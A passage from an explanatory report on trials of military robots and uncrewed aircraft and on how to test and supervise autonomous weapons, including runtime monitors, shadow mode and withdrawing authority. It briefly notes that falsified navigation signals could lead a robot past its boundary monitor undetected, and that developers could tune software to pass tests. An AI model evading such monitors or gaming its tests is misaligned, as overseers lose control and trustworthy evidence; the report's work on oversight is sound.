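A more ambitious remedy is to keep the same person and machine together for years. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) models this on military dogs. Handlers cannot see into a dog's mind, but they do not need to, because long familiarity gives them a sense of when the dog is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that people who work with opaque AI systems should likewise be handlers rather than just users.

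The handler would join the system during training, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break it. The handler would then take it into the field, decide when conditions were unsuitable, help technicians diagnose failures, and have a say in any retraining. Users who have seen only successes learn to stop checking, whereas months of provoking failures would give the handler reasons to stay wary.

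Wood only sketches the idea and reports no trial of it. Its parts resemble remedies that have worked, especially training on known failures, but those experiments were short and do not show that years of pairing would produce reliable instincts. One difficulty is that a handler may never see a rare fault. If a system fails dangerously once in 1,000 missions, a handler who has done 300 has only about a 26 percent chance of having seen it happen. Deliberately trying to break the system would improve those odds, if the handler thought of the right ways to do it.

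Software also changes in ways that dogs do not. Maven's developers delivered new versions every 90 days during the Army's exercises, and an update could make a handler's instincts obsolete overnight without making the handler less confident. Wood himself points out that networked systems can spread one error across many machines at once. A handler might know one robot well and still be unable to anticipate a fault that spreads from the rest of the fleet. An army would need to retest the handler and robot together after each significant update, much as it would test a new machine.

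Soldiers can also become attached to their robots. Wood recounts how a bomb-disposal soldier with tears in his eyes brought a damaged robot to the repair shop and asked them to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Wood suggests pairing the handler with software that moves from one robot body to another, so that losing a robot would not mean losing the partner. This might help, but attachment is a separate problem from trusting a machine too much or too little, since the soldier who ran through gunfire may have known exactly how reliable his robot was.

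## What have trials with robots and uncrewed aircraft shown?

In September 2023, the US Army told an experimental infantry company at Fort Moore, Georgia (since renamed Fort Benning), to form its first platoon of soldiers and robots. The Army calls such units human-machine integrated formations and wants their machines to meet the enemy before the soldiers do. General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, often promised never again to "trade blood for first contact", as Defense News (2024) reported.

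Military Times' *Robots in the ranks* (2023) describes an early trial in which 20 soldiers and four robotic vehicles crossed open ground to attack a building. Some robots laid a smoke screen. Others, with drones on tethers, jammed enemy signals and extended the soldiers' radio network. Small drones flew through the windows and sent back a plan of the interior. Four-legged "robot dogs" with cameras then went in to look for hazards and enemy troops.

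A second platoon, at Fort Irwin in California, was to work with armoured vehicles. Rainey said the platoon would begin with defensive positions, because the robots could not yet keep up with such a fast-moving force.

### Eighteen soldiers and their robots

*Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the Fort Moore platoon. Captain Timothy Young commanded the platoon's company, so he knew its problems well but also had an interest in its success. The platoon had 18 soldiers, with four in its headquarters, five in a drone section, and nine in a ground robot section.

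The ground section usually put machine guns on three of its robots, and each armed robot needed two soldiers, one to drive and one to fire. Two more soldiers each steered a robot dog. When the dogs were idle, their operators flew small drones to look into hollows that the armed robots couldn't see into. The armed robots had tall camera masts and tethered drones for this purpose but couldn't move with them raised.

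The soldiers learned to use all the equipment in about a week and could repair faults after two. Coordinating it in an attack was harder. The drones went furthest forward, then the ground robots, then the soldiers, and the platoon leader had to control the gaps between them. In exercises, the ground robots worked, but soldiers in the leading rifle platoon often opened fire too early, before the robots had drawn the enemy's first shots.

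RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for Army Futures Command, helps to explain why such problems persist. It notes that cohesive small units are difficult to build. In the best ones, soldiers recognise each other in the dark by silhouette and gait, and the best staffs learn their commander's style over time. A robot gives a squad few such cues. If it stops in the road, the soldiers behind may not know whether it has found somebody or lost its radio link, and they may reasonably decide to start shooting. RAND expects the Army to borrow from civilian experience with AI but to need to adapt it substantially.

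Young and Winstead judge the drones a greater success than the ground robots. In exercises, the air section destroyed whole enemy platoons and armoured vehicles before any soldier fired. The ground robots served their main purpose of drawing fire away from soldiers, but their durability, power and remote control still needed much work. Young and Winstead do not report how many exercises had these results or how the same company performed without robots. Their article is therefore evidence that the drones were useful, but it is not enough to estimate how many casualties a mixed platoon would avoid.

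### Three desert exercises

In March 2024, the platoon went to Fort Irwin for Project Convergence Capstone 4, one of a series of large exercises in which the Army tests new technology with other services and allies. A Defense News reporter watched the attack on a desert village. A large drone dropped three mortar rounds on a roof and left small rolling robots on the ground. Armed ground vehicles fired at enemy positions while soldiers moved in, and a robot dog carrying a camera walked out of the smoke.

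The attack was staged for visiting senior leaders, so it is weaker evidence than the platoon's exercises against an opposing force that could act freely. Even the demonstrations had visible failures. One robot launched a line charge, an explosive rope that clears a path through a minefield, but the charge did not explode as intended. The Army also jammed its own signals, and a friendly drone swarm fell out of the sky. Technicians fixed this by turning on a feature that manages how data travels over the drones' Wi-Fi network.

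The self-jamming problem grows with the number of machines, because every radio-controlled robot needs part of the spectrum, and so do the jammers that protect the force from enemy drones. Young and Winstead want commanders to plan frequencies as carefully as they plan movement. They also found that ground robots could work only over short distances unless a drone relayed the signal, so they would give the platoon an extra aircraft just for that. Losing that aircraft could strand every robot that depends on it.

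In March and April 2025, Capstone 5 put the whole force into one scenario, the recapture of Fort Irwin from an enemy. Robotic ground vehicles led the assault onto the base after missiles and aircraft had dealt with the air defences. Defense One's *Army's latest networked-warfare experiment 'took back' Fort Irwin* also reports that the Army did not yet have such vehicles in service. The scenario shows how commanders would like to use robots, but not whether robots can survive at the head of an assault.

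At Capstone 6, in July 2026, about 10,000 people tested more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations, according to DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*. The exercise focused mainly on a new command network. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (2026) reports that temperatures reached 50.5 degrees Celsius and that the lithium-ion batteries in drones and other robots performed poorly in the heat. One drone malfunctioned in an early test, but a Shadow drone kept its connection when the opposing force tried to disrupt its frequencies.

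That last result is encouraging, but it concerns an aircraft, which usually has a clearer line of sight to its operator than a vehicle in a gully. Two years after Capstone 4, the U.S. Army still regarded these problems as open. Its *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a briefing by its new office for autonomous systems, lists power, spectrum, bandwidth, cyber security and electronic warfare among the key challenges.

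### How many people does a robot need?

The number of operators matters because an infantry platoon is small. If it takes two soldiers to run a robot, the platoon gives up two riflemen for one machine gun that nobody has to stand behind. That could still be a good trade if it saves lives, but it doesn't make the platoon larger.

Larger robots had the same problem. In July 2024, a cavalry unit tried to run four robotic combat vehicles from two crewed control vehicles. Lacdan (2024), in *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*, reports that the unit needed a third control vehicle to work effectively and used three in its next exercise, in September. Colonel Scott Shaw, who worked on the Army's requirements for such systems, said that in some cases two soldiers were still running one robot.

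Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, whose office was developing the mixed platoons, wanted one operator to control four robots and their payloads, according to Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025). The starting point was two soldiers per robot, so this would be an eightfold increase in robots per soldier. A shared controller would help, since each type of robot had its own, but it would not be enough by itself. The British trials of 2016 found that operators lose track of their other systems when one needs their full attention, as a robot crossing broken ground under fire would, so the robots would have to do most of their own driving.

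Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes an Army Research Laboratory study, dated 30 September 2026, in which 13 soldiers spent two weeks in a simulation operating a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a shared supply of air-launched drones. People controlled the opposing force. The soldiers adapted quickly, and their workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex, which gives some reason for optimism.

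The workload measure relied on the soldiers' own sense of how hard they were working. Someone who has stopped checking a robot may feel relaxed, so it would help to know how many threats and robot errors the soldiers missed. A simulation also leaves out much of what went wrong in the desert, such as overheating batteries, unless somebody programs it in. The study is good evidence that soldiers can organise a mixed air and ground team, but much weaker evidence that the team would keep working in the field.

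### The platoons planned for 2027

In March 2025, Army officials said they would field the first mixed platoons by 2027, with one version for infantry and another for armoured units (The Washington Times, 2025). Breaking Defense's *Army eyeing first Human Machine Integrated Formations in 2027* describes three overlapping increments, with development running to fiscal year 2030. In the first, soldiers would mostly steer ground robots remotely, from fairly close, on tasks such as scouting or hiding a unit's position. In the second, better software would let fewer operators work from further away and use robots in attacks. The third would add supply runs and tactical manoeuvre by autonomous machines.

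So even the first platoons to reach the force would have been far from machine-only missions. The Army had spent years developing its own software for driving ground robots, but then gave it up after delays and turned to companies instead. Two platoons' worth of upgraded robots were due to join soldiers for an exercise at Fort Irwin between October and December 2026.

Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the future of the contracts for the mixed platoons was "up in the air". Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that its head of acquisition would decide during 2026 which parts of the effort were useful enough to keep. The Army wanted to organise its work around missions, such as breaching obstacles or reconnaissance, and choose companies for each.

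The robotic combat vehicle had already lost its place in the Army's plans. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* attributes this to cost and to doubts about whether it could survive cheap attack drones. The same doubts apply to other expensive robots. The original idea was to send a robot where a soldier would probably die, but an expensive robot would not last long there either if a cheap drone can destroy it. Brigadier General Anthony Gibbs, who heads the autonomy office, said the Army had turned to cheaper machines that it could afford to lose in large numbers.

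In October 2026, the Army announced broader plans with later dates. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that an order from the acting Army secretary created a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and gave priority to fielding several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal year 2028, which ends in September 2028. These include combat vehicles, obstacle-clearing systems and robots that work with crewed vehicles. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) adds that different corps will test units including an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company and an autonomous breaching company. A company is several times the size of a platoon, so the Army is planning larger experiments before it has shown that the small units work reliably.

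The Army also shut a 600-member experimental drone battalion in Europe less than a year after launching it, according to Military Times' *LaNeve to industry* (2026). The battalion was one of the units that could have built up experience, but Major General Christopher Norrie explained that the Army preferred to spread drones through all its units so that all of them would learn. That argument is reasonable for small attack drones, which a squad can use by itself, but less persuasive for mixed formations, where the hardest lessons seem to be about coordination and a unit needs time together to learn them.

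The Army has at least begun to train leaders for this. *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* (Murnin, 2026) describes a three-week pilot course in which officers and senior sergeants plan attacks with robots against an instructor who plays a thinking enemy. They also study spectrum management and the effects of terrain and weather. Still, a member of Gibbs's audience who had worked on Army robotics for several years asked whether all this was "just another reset". That will depend on whether soldiers keep the same machines long enough to find their faults, and the 2027 date now looks doubtful.

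### Dogfights with a pilot aboard

In 2019, DARPA began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which used dogfights between fighter aircraft to study how far pilots would trust software. A dogfight is a close-range fight in which each aircraft tries to get behind the other. DARPA hoped that pilots could eventually leave the manoeuvring to software and focus on directing the wider battle.

In August 2020, software from Heron Systems, a small American company, won a simulated dogfighting tournament against seven other teams and then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights. The conditions favoured the software. It knew exactly where its opponent was, which real sensors can't guarantee, and it made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training. The result showed that software could master fast manoeuvring when it had perfect information and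 a crash would do no harm.

Testing then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. In December 2022, AI software flew it against simulated opponents with safety pilots aboard who could take back control. DARPA reported no major problems, but the aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulation. In September 2023, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 in the air. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. The software began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacking ones.

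DARPA said that the safety pilots did not have to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Officials did not say who won. At this stage, winning mattered less than whether software that had learned by trial and error would follow the safety rules in a real aircraft, and it seems to have done so in these fights. But the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 test flights, so the first and last flights used different versions. Twenty-one flights would also be far too few to establish a low failure rate even if the software had stayed the same.

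The safety pilots allowed engineers to try a new version, see where its behaviour differed from the simulation and correct it, without first proving that it would never make a dangerous mistake. If it did make one, a pilot at a sensible height would usually have a few seconds to recover.

ACE also tried to measure trust through behaviour. In flights with the University of Iowa, researchers gave a battle-management task on a screen to a pilot who was not flying the aircraft. They recorded how long the pilot looked outside to check on the flying instead of working on the task. A pilot who keeps looking outside presumably does not trust the automation much.

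Unlike a questionnaire, this method records what pilots do, but it cannot show whether their trust is calibrated. To test that, researchers would have to make the automation fail on some flights and see whether pilots check it more often when conditions make failure likely.

### Who consents when an uncrewed aircraft fires?

Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, is an uncrewed jet, a little under 12 metres long, that flies with crewed aircraft. It first flew in February 2021, before the X-62A trials, but was tested unarmed for nearly five years. On 8 December 2025, an MQ-28 fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile and destroyed a target drone. It was the second uncrewed combat aircraft to destroy an aerial target with a missile beyond visual range, after Turkey's Kızılelma.

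The MQ-28 flew with two crewed aircraft, a Super Hornet fighter and an E-7 radar aircraft that carried the MQ-28's operator. Boeing said the operator gave only four major commands: take off, patrol, commit to the interception, and arm and fire.

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Ordering take-off and patrol | Operator aboard the E-7 |
| Flying, including in formation | MQ-28's software |
| Identifying and tracking the target | Super Hornet |
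| Ordering the interception | Operator aboard the E-7 |
| Adjusting course towards the target | MQ-28's software |
| Consenting to the shot | Operator aboard the E-7 |
| Guiding the missile in mid-flight | MQ-28 |

The machine flew itself but did not choose whom to attack. Another aircraft identified the target, so, unlike the Patriot crew in 2003, the person giving consent did not have to rely only on the machine that would fire.

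The test was still easy for the operator. The target was a drone in a planned test, so the operator was unlikely to mistake an airliner for an enemy. The operator also didn't have to supervise several aircraft at once, although being able to do so is one of the main reasons for buying uncrewed aircraft. If four uncrewed jets needed permission to fire within the same ten seconds, the operator would have 2.5 seconds for each decision, which is hardly enough for meaningful consent.

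Consent also requires a working link, so an enemy that jams the connection between the E-7 and the MQ-28 may be able to stop the MQ-28 from firing without shooting it down. Boeing plans a version with longer-range communications and room for missiles inside the body, and expects to begin building it in 2027. Australia originally planned to have the MQ-28 in service in 2024–25 and now expects it to be operational in 2028.

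The US Air Force is developing similar aircraft under the name Collaborative Combat Aircraft. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. Anduril said its aircraft followed a mission plan, controlled its own throttle and returned to land at the push of a button, while an operator watched. The Air Force has separated the flight software from the mission software so that it can replace the mission software without redoing all the safety tests on the flight software. Air Force leaders have said that people will decide whether to use lethal force.

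### Why the ground is harder

The air trials follow four stages. Software starts in simulation, moves to a test aircraft with a pilot, then flies an unarmed aircraft without one, and finally flies an aircraft whose weapons need human consent to fire. No single program has completed all four. The dogfighting software flew on the X-62A test aircraft, while the MQ-28 reached the live weapons stage with a long-range shot that required much less violent manoeuvring. This is a sensible order for testing, but success in the final stage with one task doesn't qualify a machine for a harder one.

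| Step | In the air | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Dogfights in 2020 | Virtual exercises for the Fort Moore platoon, then the 13-soldier study in 2026 |
| Person aboard who can take over | X-62A, 2022–2023 | Possible with self-driving squad vehicles, but not with small robots |
| Uncrewed and unarmed | MQ-28 from 2021, US prototypes from 2025 | Load carriers and robot dogs, often under remote control |
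| Armed, with human consent | MQ-28 in December 2025 | Machine guns that soldiers aim and fire remotely |

The ground robots carried machine guns by 2024, but soldiers steered them and aimed the guns. That makes them closer to the remotely piloted Reaper, which carried weapons long before any of these trials, than to an MQ-28 that flies itself. The Army armed the robots before they could reliably drive, while developers of the new aircraft got them flying reliably before adding weapons.

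Driving is the main difficulty for ground robots. Most of the sky is empty, and engineers can predict fairly well how an aircraft will respond to its controls. On the ground, software must tell a bush the vehicle can flatten from one that hides a tree stump, and a puddle from a flooded crater. In 2024, Major General Glenn Dean, then in charge of the Army's ground combat vehicles, said industry was "nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". Military Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle* (2025) quotes him as adding that the Army's tests up to then had been on trails and unimproved roads, so they weren't truly off-road.

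Errors also have different consequences in the air and on the ground. An aircraft that loses its link can often climb, circle or fly home by a planned route. A ground robot has no equally safe default. If it stops in a lane through a minefield, it blocks the soldiers behind it, and the enemy may capture it. If it keeps going, it may run over a wounded man. The right response depends on where the robot is and who is nearby, which its software is least reliable at determining.

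The Army is turning to the Infantry Squad Vehicle, an ordinary crewed truck that companies are fitting with self-driving software. This could supply the missing step, because a driver could sit behind the wheel during tests and take over at the edge of a ditch, as the X-62A's safety pilots could in flight. Engineers could then record the software's mistakes over thousands of hours of driving at little cost. The driver would also feel the terrain, which someone watching a camera feed cannot.

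A harder trial is due in early 2027, when the Army plans to assess robots that clear mines and obstacles under enemy fire, out of their operators' line of sight. In July 2026 it chose four companies to build prototypes. In an analysis reported by Military Times, Dave Rowland, a retired colonel, and Brian Hester, a retired command sergeant major, argue that brigades should train with many such machines before the technology is perfect, so that they discover failures at home. They also note that most of Ukraine's ground robots still depend on remote operators. If the breaching robots do too, the trial will test the radio links at least as much as the software, and the Army should record every time an operator has to take over.

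## What evidence would justify sending machines alone?

A commander who wants to send robots into the trench alone needs to know how they behave when nobody corrects them. Most trials can't show this, because people steer, approve or take over when something looks wrong. To gather this evidence, an armed force could state the task and operating conditions, set a tolerable failure rate, and test the machine in simulation and on ranges. It could then run the software in shadow mode, recording what the software would have done while people do the task. After that, it could release the machine under supervision, widen its authority task by task, and withdraw that authority after failures.

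American guidance covers most of these steps, mainly in two Department of Defense documents. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers advice on earlier testing. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set requirements and guidebooks explain in detail how to carry them out.

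| Step | Closest US guidance | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| State the task and operating conditions | The manual requires testers to define the "operational space"; the guidebook recommends certifying individual tasks | How narrow a task should be |
| Set a tolerable failure rate | The manual requires measures such as accuracy | The rate itself |
| Test in simulation and on ranges | Both documents, in detail | How many trials are enough |
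| Run in shadow mode | None: the manual doesn't mention it, and the guidebook's list of methods has no entry for it | The whole step |
| Release under supervision | The manual requires monitoring of systems in service | Whether a person must supervise at first |
| Widen authority by task | The guidebook recommends certification in increments | Nothing in the manual requires it |
| Withdraw authority after failures | The manual requires testers to support ways to disengage a system or return it to a safer mode | How many failures should trigger this |

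The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. Excluding reinforcement learning leaves a large gap because the X-62A's dogfighting software was trained with it.

### What counts as failure?

"Seize the trench" is too broad a task to test. The guidebook recommends breaking complex tasks into smaller ones and certifying a machine for each, much as a soldier qualifies on one weapon at a time. For the trench, the smaller tasks might be reaching the wood, finding people, telling fighters from others, recognising surrender and ceasing fire. A robot could then be certified to reach the wood and look for people, but not to shoot.

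The operating conditions need to be specified as carefully as the task. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle built for marked American roads that must then drive in Britain, on the other side of the road. A statement for the trench robots might specify daylight, dry ground, no civilians within a kilometre and no more than two hours of operation. If any of these conditions isn't met, the test results no longer support the mission.

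Different failures also need different limits. A commander might accept robots getting stuck in one mission out of twenty, but not robots shooting a soldier in one surrender out of twenty. The guidebook suggests using human performance as a baseline, but warns that suitable standards may not exist. Armies don't have reliable figures for how often soldiers misread a surrender in poor light, so testers would probably have to put soldiers through the same staged encounters as the robots.

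The British tool *Principles into Practice*, made with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also ties reliability to the mission, including whether failure could kill people or break international law. This is sensible, but somebody still has to set the required rate before testing starts. Otherwise, people will be strongly tempted to accept whatever rate the machine achieves.

For some decisions, even experts disagree about what counts as a failure. DARPA began its In the Moment programme in 2022 to study such cases, starting with medical triage, where a medic with too many casualties must decide whom to treat first. Researchers identify attributes that shape trusted medics' choices and build software that can match those attributes. Under DARPA's evaluation plan, people and algorithms face the same scenarios. Triage professionals then review the choices without knowing whether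 a person or an algorithm made them, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

However, willingness to delegate measures trust, not whether more patients survive, and experts can make the same mistake, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Evaluators would also need to compare the results with how often experts agree with each other. If two experienced medics make the same choice in 70 percent of cases, software that matches one of them 70 percent of the time agrees with that medic about as often as a colleague does.

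A later DARPA programme, ASIMOV, aims to create benchmarks for how ethically difficult military situations are and how ready autonomous systems are to handle them. Neither programme has yet provided an accepted test for an attack on a trench, where, unlike in triage, the people the machine assesses may be trying to deceive it.

### From simulation to the range

According to the guidebook, the combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and other factors that a machine might face could easily number in the billions to trillions. Just ten factors with ten settings each give ten billion combinations.

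Simulation can cover far more situations than live trials can. The guidebook recommends starting with one component, such as a target detector and its camera, then testing larger assemblies and finally the whole machine. The software first runs in a simulated world, then on the computer it will use in service, which shows whether it decides fast enough. Next, the real vehicle faces simulated threats. It then goes through live trials on a closed track, followed by realistic exercises with other units.

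Each stage of testing gives up some coverage for realism. Simulations can run through huge numbers of cases only because they simplify, while the most realistic tests are expensive and cover few cases. A useful compromise is to have software search the simulation for conditions where the machine's performance changes sharply, and then test those conditions on the range. If the simulated robot recognises people well until smoke hides half of each body, testers can concentrate their live trials on similar conditions. This method won't help with anything the simulation omits, such as mud on the lens.

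Testers also need data the developers have never seen. The Department of Defense manual requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and includes unfamiliar cases. Otherwise, a developer could tune the software to pass, and the results would overstate how well it handles new situations.

The final trials should resemble combat as closely as possible. The Defense Science Board (2024) describes developmental testing as checking whether a system can meet its design requirements. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the campaign group POGO, explains that operational testing checks whether the system is useful in combat. A robot could meet every requirement for speed, range and accuracy and still be useless if soldiers can't recharge it near the front.

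### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a robot has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So 30 clean trials, which would make an impressive demonstration, support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. Supporting a claim that it is below 1 percent takes 300 clean trials, and below 0.1 percent takes 3,000.

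Any failure makes the claim more expensive:

| Failures seen | Trials needed to support a rate below 1% | Trials needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |
| 3 | About 780 | About 7,800 |

A robot that barely meets the standard will usually fail a test like this. If its true failure rate is 0.1 percent, it has about a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance, it could fail no more than about once in 28,000 trials. Testers should therefore plan for more trials and decide in advance how many failures to allow.

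Engineers also have to set the number of trials in advance. Suppose they stop after each failure, make a repair that doesn't help, and restart the count until they get 300 trials in a row without a failure. A robot that fails 1 percent of the time will eventually pass by luck.

### What breaks the arithmetic

The rule gives an average for the conditions in the test, and it counts only trials in which the failure could have happened. If someone tries to surrender in 20 of 300 trials, only those 20 test whether the robot recognises surrender. Even if it recognises all 20, the upper bound on its failure rate at that task is about 14 percent.

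Trials in similar places are not fully independent. Suppose testers run 30 trials at each of ten sites, and the result depends entirely on the site. They have ten independent results, not 300, and if none is a failure, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26 percent. Real trials usually fall somewhere between full independence and complete dependence on the site, so another 30 trials on a new kind of ground may be worth more than another 300 on a familiar one.

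An enemy who adapts is a more serious problem, because the enemy can choose the conditions. A robot that fails only when it sees one pattern of camouflage netting would have a failure rate of 0.1 percent in testing if that pattern appeared in one test scene out of 1,000. Once defenders discovered the weakness, they would hang that netting over every trench, and the rate would approach 100 percent. The guidebook recommends adversarial testing, in which testers play the enemy and look for weaknesses, but acknowledges that their assumptions may not match what a real enemy does. Paying testers for each new way they find to fool the robot would give them a reason to be inventive.

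Software updates add to the difficulty because, strictly, the rule applies to one version of the software, and testing must start again with each new one. If developers released an update every 90 days, as they did with Maven during the Army's exercises, testers would need 33 clean trials a day to support a 0.1 percent failure rate before the next release. They could reuse some earlier evidence if engineers showed that an update did not change the relevant software, but this is hard to show for a large neural network after retraining. The manual requires a plan for monitoring changes in the system or its surroundings that may call for more tests.

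A low failure rate may also hide the risk that many machines fail together. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, warns that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways, possibly at the same time. Suppose each of 20 robots fails in 1 percent of missions. If the failures are independent, more than two robots will almost never fail in the same mission. If the failures come from a shared fault that is triggered in all 20 robots at once, they will all fail together in one mission out of 100. A commander planning a machine-only assault needs to know which case applies, and testing one robot at a time won't show this.

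### Ten errors or fifty?

Years of good results in a support role don't make this testing unnecessary, because people and the machine produced those results together. If a team makes 10 bad decisions in 1,000, and its people catch 80 percent of the machine's errors and add none of their own, then those 10 are the 20 percent they missed. The machine alone would have made 50.

If a human-machine team made 10 errors, the machine alone would have made 20 if people caught half of its errors, or 200 if they caught 95 percent. A commander who sees only the team's results can't tell which. Measuring the machine's own error rate requires logs of its output before people changed it. The logs should also record the software version, the conditions and what the person changed.

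People improve the record in less visible ways too. They switch the software off in bad weather, as soldiers did at Scarlet Dragon, so the logs contain few difficult cases. They also correct the software's inputs and ignore requests that make no sense. IDA notes that human training and common sense have traditionally prevented some failures that testers will have to check for explicitly once machines replace human judgment. For example, nobody may think to give a robot a rule against following a retreating enemy into a burning building, because a soldier doesn't need one.

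A system's good record in one role also doesn't reliably predict its performance in another. The guidebook on autonomous systems doesn't cover decision aids that take no physical action, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers AI-enabled systems separately. A system that moves from giving advice to taking action therefore needs new tests, even if most of its code stays the same.

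### Shadow mode

Shadow mode produces the missing logs without giving the machine any control. An operator drives a robot to the trench by remote control while the robot's software receives the same camera images and records where it would have steered, whom it would have classed as a fighter and when it would have fired. Reviewers then judge both sets of choices without knowing which came from the operator, since the operator may have been wrong.

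DefenseScoop's *Pentagon may take a page out of Tesla's playbook* reports that the Pentagon was considering running extra algorithms on its platforms in this way, as Tesla has done with its cars, but not that it required this. The guidebook comes closest with "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording what a system perceives and how it reaches its decisions. Those tools could support shadow mode, but a force could also use them only when the machine is in control and never collect the data needed to compare it with people.

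Remote control is useful preparation for autonomy, mainly because it produces a lot of data, provided the force keeps the recordings. If 20 remotely driven robots each made 50 recordable decisions a day, they would make 60,000 in 60 days. The decisions would not all be independent, but they would be made on real ground, in real weather and, in wartime, against a real enemy.

Once the software and the operator disagree, a shadow-mode recording no longer shows what would have happened under the software's control. If the software would have steered left round a crater and the operator went right, nobody learns whether the robot would have got stuck on the left. Shadow mode is therefore better for testing individual decisions than whole missions. Reliability on the two can differ greatly, because a machine that makes the right choice 99.9 percent of the time has only about a 61 percent chance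 of making 500 independent choices without an error.

The enemy also has no reason to deceive software that isn't controlling anything. Defenders facing a remotely driven robot will try to fool its operator, and until the software takes over, they may not use tricks that work on it. A good record in shadow mode therefore justifies moving to a supervised release, but not to an unsupervised mission.

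### Limits while the machine is running

Testing can't find every fault, so a machine needs limits that work even when its main software is wrong. Engineers call this runtime assurance. The guidebook describes it as a predictable "wrapper" around the autonomous software, with the authority to step in and put the machine into a safe condition. The main software proposes an action, a simpler monitor checks it against fixed limits, and a backup controller takes over if the action would break them.

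A monitor that keeps a robot inside a geographic boundary must intervene before the robot reaches the line, because the robot needs room to stop. At 5 metres a second, with half a second to react and brakes that slow it by 2 metres a second every second, the robot needs about 9 metres. The monitor must therefore intervene at least that far from the boundary, and further away on wet grass.

The monitor and the backup can be much simpler than the software they restrain, so they suit formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a design obeys a rule in every state of a model. Engineers may be able to prove that the backup always applies the brakes when the monitor signals it to, whereas they would struggle to prove much about a neural network that recognises people. The guidebook also recommends isolating critical code, so that a fault in the main software is less likely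 to disable the monitor or the backup.

Time limits reduce the number of chances to fail. For a machine that is right 99.9 percent of the time, cutting a mission from 500 decisions to 50 lowers the chance of at least one error from 39 percent to about 5 percent. A time limit also gives the situation less time to change after the commander last looks at it.

These limits work much better for rules about position, time and ammunition, which are easy to measure, than for a rule such as "Do not shoot anyone who is surrendering". To enforce that rule, the monitor would have to recognise surrender, which is the difficult task it is supposed to be checking. Even a geographic boundary works only if the robot's position estimate is correct, and an enemy who falsifies satellite navigation signals could lead the robot across it without the monitor detecting a violation. An independent position estimate,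 for instance from counting wheel turns, would help expose this.

Defining a safe boundary across many conditions at once is a significant challenge, according to the guidebook. A force also has to choose the safe condition. For a gun, this is usually to stop firing, which may be acceptable in an attack with no soldiers present but dangerous if the gun is protecting somebody. For a ground robot, stopping is not always safe. Runtime limits can therefore contain some of the harm from an untested situation, but they can't replace evidence that the robot chooses its targets correctly.

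### Giving authority and taking it back

During a supervised release, the force should count every intervention as a possible failure until reviewers have examined it. If supervisors step in on 40 of 1,000 missions and another 10 go wrong, the force should start with a count of 50, although some of the interventions will turn out to be unnecessary. This count also gives the force an early warning, because near misses are more common than disasters.

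Machines should first gain authority over tasks where mistakes do little harm and people can undo them. A robot might begin by choosing its route across empty ground, then go on to carry supplies and watch a position. Permission to fire at vehicles would need separate evidence, and permission to fire at people would need still more. The guidebook supports withholding certification for any task where a system has not proved trustworthy enough. This lets people use a machine for what it does well without treating it as ready for everything.

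The manual requires programme managers to set criteria for further tests after a system enters service, but it doesn't specify them. A force could work them out from its tolerable failure rate. Suppose the limit is one serious failure in 1,000 missions and the robots have three in their first 500. If their true failure rate were at the limit, the chance of three or more failures would be only about 1.4 percent, so the force should withdraw their authority for that task. The chance of two or more would be about 9 percent, so two failures would justify an investigation but would be weaker evidence that the rate is too high. A single failure that kills civilians might justify suspension whatever the statistics.

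Because the machines share software, a suspension should normally cover all of them. A commander may find this hard to accept in the middle of an offensive, after reassigning the soldiers who used to do the job. Keeping enough trained people to take the task back is expensive, but without them the force can't in practice withdraw the machines' authority.

### Who will do the testing?

The Pentagon was short of testing capacity even before it cut its own watchdog. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, thinks the department "is not well postured yet" to test AI or other software that needs continuous updating.

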